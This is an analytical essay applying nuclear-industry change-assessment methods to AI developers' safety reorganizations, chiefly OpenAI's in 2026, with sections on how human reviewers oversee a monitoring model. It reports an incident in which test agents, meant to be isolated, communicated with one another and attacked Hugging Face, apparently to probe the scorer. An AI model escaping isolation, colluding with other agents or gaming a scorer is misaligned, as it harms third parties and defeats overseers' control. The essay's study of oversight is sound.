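If reviewers lose skill and recognize half as many problems, they must read twice as large a sample to find the same number. The developer can measure their skill by planting known problems among the transcripts. Reviewers should also record their own verdict before they see the model's, so that its reasoning doesn't influence them.

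The same planted problems can test how independent the checker is of the models it monitors. If most of the problems it misses are ones those models also fail to recognize, adding more copies of it won't help, and the developer needs another kind of monitor.

Some reviewers should regularly do the whole job without the model to retain the skill. The British Energy audit's test was whether staff could take over the work themselves. For AI systems, that test seems more suitable than ONR's current standard, which is less demanding. A developer can replace a poor contractor with another firm, but a flaw in a model affects every copy at once, and other models may share it.

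The developer also needs a plan in case it has to stop trusting the model. It could run the model alongside all ten reviewers for several months, with a hold point before each reduction in the team, and switch the model off for a week to see whether the remaining staff can cover the most important transcripts. The developer could not fully return to the old arrangement, because ten people cannot read 20,000 transcripts. It should therefore decide in advance which products or internal uses it would restrict if it stopped trusting the model.

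## OpenAI's safety reorganizations of 2026, assessed by the nuclear method

OpenAI changed its safety organization several times in 2026. Outsiders know enough about the July changes to begin but not finish the assessment that a UK nuclear licensee would have to write before such a reorganization.

### The changes from February to October

In February, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had taken over some projects from AGI Readiness, one of the two teams it closed in 2024. In September 2024, Sam Altman chose Josh Achiam to lead the mission alignment work and wanted him to work across the company to get "all pieces (and culture) right" for its mission, according to Sakshi Post's *3 top OpenAI executives depart as Sam Altman rejigs leadership team*.

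In July, OpenAI merged safety with research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, which Wired reported on 10 July. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. A day earlier, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) had reported that a top safety and policy executive, probably Heidecke, would leave on 24 July.

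In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team rated models' risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Achiam and the company's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, had also left by then.

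OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, which they deny. Around the same time, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticized its culture in an essay in The Atlantic. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

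OpenAI also regained an experienced employee in October, when Aleksander Madry, a former head of Preparedness who had left in May, announced that he was coming back to work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Infobae reports that neither man specified Madry's formal role.

### What is in dispute

OpenAI and its critics agree on more than the headlines suggest:

| Event | Not in dispute | In dispute |
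| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparedness, July | Different leaders are responsible for different catastrophic risks | Whether the Preparedness team still exists |
| Dismissals, October | OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety | Whether they mishandled sensitive information, and whether this was the real reason |
| Robinson's resignation, October | He held a senior safety role and left | Whether OpenAI takes enough care |

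On Preparedness, OpenAI told ETV Bharat that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin points out that this matches the arrangement the Financial Times described. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

The change may also have started earlier. In April 2025, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had spread its preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under its Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI may then have rebuilt a central team and split it in July 2026, or it may have split only what was left. A list of who did what on 30 June and on 1 August 2026 would show which happened.

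Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigators, says the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been unable to get the IT department to remove access she no longer needed. In a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had found violations beyond those discussed in the researchers' open letter but did not describe them. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the investigation's findings.

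### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked. The dates, several of them from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, show how the attack fits among the reorganizations:

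| Date in July 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| By the 10th | Chen's memo merges safety with research |
| 11th to 13th | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16th | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20th | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| End of the month | OpenAI reportedly dissolves the Preparedness team |

The reported dissolution cannot have caused an attack that ended more than two weeks earlier. Chen's memo came before the attack, but probably by only a few days, and OpenAI had probably designed the test before the memo. The merger therefore probably did not cause the attack, though Heidecke's approaching departure might have distracted some of the people involved.

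Older changes, such as the end of Mission Alignment in February or the redistribution of preparedness work in 2025, came early enough to have contributed. That is weak evidence that they did, because OpenAI reorganizes so often that an incident at almost any time would follow some reorganization. Anthropic and Meta models also reached real organizations' systems during tests, so poor isolation was not unique to OpenAI.

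To show that an earlier change mattered, investigators would have to trace a specific duty, as the Chemical Safety Board did with the control-room post at Texas City. They would need to find out who used to check that test environments were sealed, who took over that duty and when, and whether the new person or team had the time and skill to do it.

### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

Robinson objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He said in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked well for chatbots but that agents acting in the world need much more rigour. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI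 employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. If a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, for example, another check should catch the mistake before the aircraft takes off.

According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also says developers across the industry should rely more on safety expertise from other fields and need new science to make sure more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

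A reorganization can easily destroy redundancy. Suppose two people independently check whether a test environment is sealed, and each misses 1 fault in 20. Together they miss 1 in 400. If a merger leaves one person doing both checks, that person may miss the same fault twice, and the combined miss rate could rise to 1 in 20, even though the procedure still lists two checks.

Robinson saw many launches from the inside, so his account deserves weight, but it is one person's judgement of a large company. His main complaint is about speed and overconfidence. Assessing reorganizations would not fix either, though it would give staff a formal chance to object.

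### Functions affected and category

The July changes affected at least four of the eight safety functions on which developers' claims depend:

| Function | Change in July | Possible result if done badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Separate leaders for separate risks | Nobody tests a dangerous combination of abilities |
| Safeguards against misuse | The reported dissolution split up the team that designed containment measures | A safeguard has no owner |
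| Alignment testing | Safety teams report to an executive with research duties | Testing gives way to the training schedule |
| Independent challenge | The head of safety reports to the same executive | An objection goes no further |

Under ONR's approach, OpenAI would have to categorize these changes before counting any planned safeguards. The merger and the Preparedness change should each be at least Category 2, because a mistake in assessing catastrophic risk could affect every new model and people far outside the company. A manager could argue for Category 3 because it includes transfers of duties between departments, but it covers only changes that can do no more than minor harm in one part of an organization. Together, the two changes belong in Category 1, because ONR tells licensees to choose the higher category in borderline cases.

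This result does not depend on whether OpenAI "disbanded" the team. If the division of responsibility was new in July, OpenAI should have assessed its risks then, even if the Preparedness name survived. If the division dated entirely from 2025, OpenAI should have assessed it that year, and the July assessment would mainly concern the merger and the change of leader.

Jain's appointment also needs more than a check of her qualifications. ONR exempts like-for-like replacements, but OpenAI changed the reporting line above the post at the same time.

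### Judging the year's changes together

Some of the year's changes affected safety work with a broad scope. Mission Alignment worked across the whole company, the Preparedness team assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk, and Robinson's reports covered each major launch. An assessor who reviewed each change separately might conclude that other people could do the work, but one who reviewed them together would ask who still examined OpenAI's safety as a whole.

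A licensee would write an overarching proposal for the merger and the Preparedness change, and add Mission Alignment to the assessment of cumulative effects. The July plan could not have included Robinson's resignation, but when he left, OpenAI should have checked whether the plan relied on him.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three dismissed researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A company that believes someone has leaked secrets can't wait 20 working days to remove that person's access, but it can decide the same day who will take over the investigation and the contact with METR. It needs to do so whichever side is right about the reason for the dismissals.

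The three also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. If so, the damage would extend well beyond the loss of three jobs, because managers depend on staff to report problems. OpenAI's assurance that it welcomes criticism does not by itself show whether staff believe it.

### Questions the assessment would have to answer

Public information gives partial answers to some of the main questions:

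| Question | What is public | Record that would help settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who combines the separate risk ratings? | Jain oversees the leaders, and the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework | Working papers for the first model rated after July |
| Does every old task have an owner? | OpenAI named three subject areas with leaders | Task lists from before and after the change |
| Do the new owners have enough time? | OpenAI has named safety teams but not given their sizes | Hours needed and available for each function |
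| Who can refuse a request for delay? | Glaese oversees safety and has research duties; the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | A log of requests and decisions |
| Did anyone recheck the plan after 20 July? | OpenAI does not appear to have published a recheck | The approval date and any revised risk assessment |

The last question may be the most important. ONR expects a licensee to recheck its assessment if circumstances change before it carries out the plan. By 20 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had probably attacked another company, and it needed experienced safety staff to find out why. That might have made late July a bad time to carry out a plan that had looked sensible at the start of the month.

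OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is some evidence that the new arrangement worked. In September the company rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating it had never given any model before. According to Infobae, it also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. The evidence is limited because staff may have done much of the testing before the end of July, and because a subject leader is most likely to catch a risk that falls within one subject. A model just below the threshold in two areas would be a harder test of the arrangement.

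Outside assessors might eventually fill some of the gaps. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable.

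Apollo's assessors examine models and monitoring more than staffing, and their access to employees is limited. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee contacts them without prior approval, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Under the present terms, an assessor might find that a monitoring system was flawed without learning that the person who used to maintain it had moved to another team.

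### Hold points and leading indicators

A careful plan for July would have had at least three hold points:

1. Before the old team stopped work, the new owners would assess one model alongside it and explain any differences in the ratings.
2. Before the first release under the new structure, someone outside Glaese's organization would check the combined assessment, including risks that cross subject boundaries.
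3. After six months, OpenAI would review the arrangement before making it permanent or reorganizing safety again.

OpenAI would also need a way to reverse the reorganization. It could keep a list of the former team's members and duties, and give the head of safety authority to reassemble the team if those who took over its duties missed something important.

Useful leading indicators would include the time between receiving a near-final model and completing each risk rating, the number of overdue repairs from the Hugging Face investigation, and the hours that safety staff spend on other research. Managers should set limits in advance. For example, the next step would wait if more than a tenth of planned safety hours went to other work for two months in a row.

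OpenAI could also track how many safety concerns employees raise. If the number fell after 1 October, it could use confidential interviews to find out whether employees were raising fewer concerns because they were afraid to.

### A transfer that added safety staff

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is also an organizational change, but its effect is likely to be in a different direction. If the engineers contribute little, Anthropic may have wasted their time but kept its existing safety staff.

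The transfer could still cause harm. New staff need training and access to sensitive systems, and experienced colleagues have to supervise them. If each engineer took up 150 hours of colleagues' time in the first year, as in the earlier example of a nuclear trainee, the total would be 22,500 hours. That is all the available time of about 17 people, at the 1,350 hours a year each used in that example. A security team that didn't plan for this could be weaker for several months. The products the engineers left might also lose people who fixed security faults.

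Anthropic would therefore need a risk assessment, probably in a lower category than the one for OpenAI's July changes, and a check that the engineers' hours moved. The transfer doesn't address every function. Security engineers can stop an agent from leaving a test environment, but they may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

### Whether fast-growing companies change too often

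An AI developer could object that it would never finish assessing its own reorganizations. OpenAI alone had enough changes in 2026 to make this a serious concern. In November it split up its robotics team, which it had closed in 2020 and restarted in 2024. UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that the researchers joined Chen's research group and the hardware staff joined the product organization. Several commercial executives also left or changed jobs during the year.

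Screening would deal with most of these quickly:

| Change in 2026 | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The chief revenue officer leaves | Category 4, unless the post had safety duties |
| The robotics team splits up | Category 3, with a check on who tests robots for physical safety |
| Mission Alignment closes | Category 2 or 3, depending on which safety work relied on it |
| Safety merges with research and preparedness work is divided | Category 1, as one programme |
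| Robinson resigns | Cover his duties at once, and assess any lasting change to the post |

Only one programme on this list clearly needs the full procedure. Under ONR's rules, a company dividing its Preparedness team on 31 July would have had to give notice by 3 July, even if the change were only Category 2. The attack would then have fallen within the notice period, and once OpenAI traced it, the regulator could have asked to review the reorganization plan.

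Four weeks is a long time at a company that releases models every few months, but OpenAI paused some training and delayed parts of Astra's development that summer, so it could presumably have delayed a reorganization too. If a developer reorganizes its catastrophic-risk work too often to assess each change, it should probably reorganize less often.

### Safety staff inside research teams

A stronger objection is that OpenAI's new structure may be better than the old one. OpenAI emphasizes that each major risk has a strong research leader. A biologist may judge biological risks better than a general safety manager, and testers who work beside the people training a model can find problems while they are still easy to fix. A leader responsible for both research and safety could also change a training run without first persuading another department.

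The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest for that leader, who has to judge whether a safety concern is serious enough to slow research she is also responsible for. ONR warns against making one person responsible for both an activity and its oversight. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its nonprofit's safety committee can provide separate oversight, but only if concerns reach them.

Constantin argues that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This is true of the arrangement the Financial Times described, but all three leaders report to Jain, so she may have that overview herself. It would then depend on how much time she had and who could replace her. The Safety Advisory Group could help maintain the overview, although OpenAI said in 2025 that the group's leadership rotated every year.

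A company could lose this overview without losing any staff. In an invented example, a team of 20 has 15 people who test individual risks and five who compare results, look for dangerous combinations and keep standards consistent. If the company divides all 20 among three subject groups, a third more people test individual risks, but nobody compares results across the groups unless told to. Three subjects give three possible pairs of risks and one combination of all three. One such pair would be a model that can both break into computer systems and improve copies of itself without supervision.

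The best arrangement is probably a mixture, with most testers working inside research teams and a small separate group combining their results, repeating some of their tests and reporting directly to the board's committee. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have published data comparing the two structures, so assessors should check whether each function works and let the company choose which teams its staff work in.

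### Whether reassessment protects bad structures

Reassessment could also make a poor structure harder to replace. The old arrangement had not prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened before the reported dissolution. If managers must justify every improvement at length but don't have to justify keeping the current structure, they will tend to keep it.

ONR partly avoids this by not assuming that a licensee's existing structure is adequate and by expecting the licensee to review its baseline every year. An AI developer should likewise compare the risks of a proposed change with those of keeping the current structure. After an incident, it may need to act before the full assessment is ready. It could move people at once, set an end date for the emergency arrangement and complete the assessment before then.

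The procedure would still favour the existing structure somewhat, because harm from a new structure is easier to blame on a particular manager than harm from an old one. An independent reviewer could reduce this bias by asking the same questions about both. If OpenAI had wanted to dissolve the Preparedness team because the team had failed to prevent the July attack, that would have been a good reason to consider a change, but the company would still have needed to show which failure the new structure would correct.
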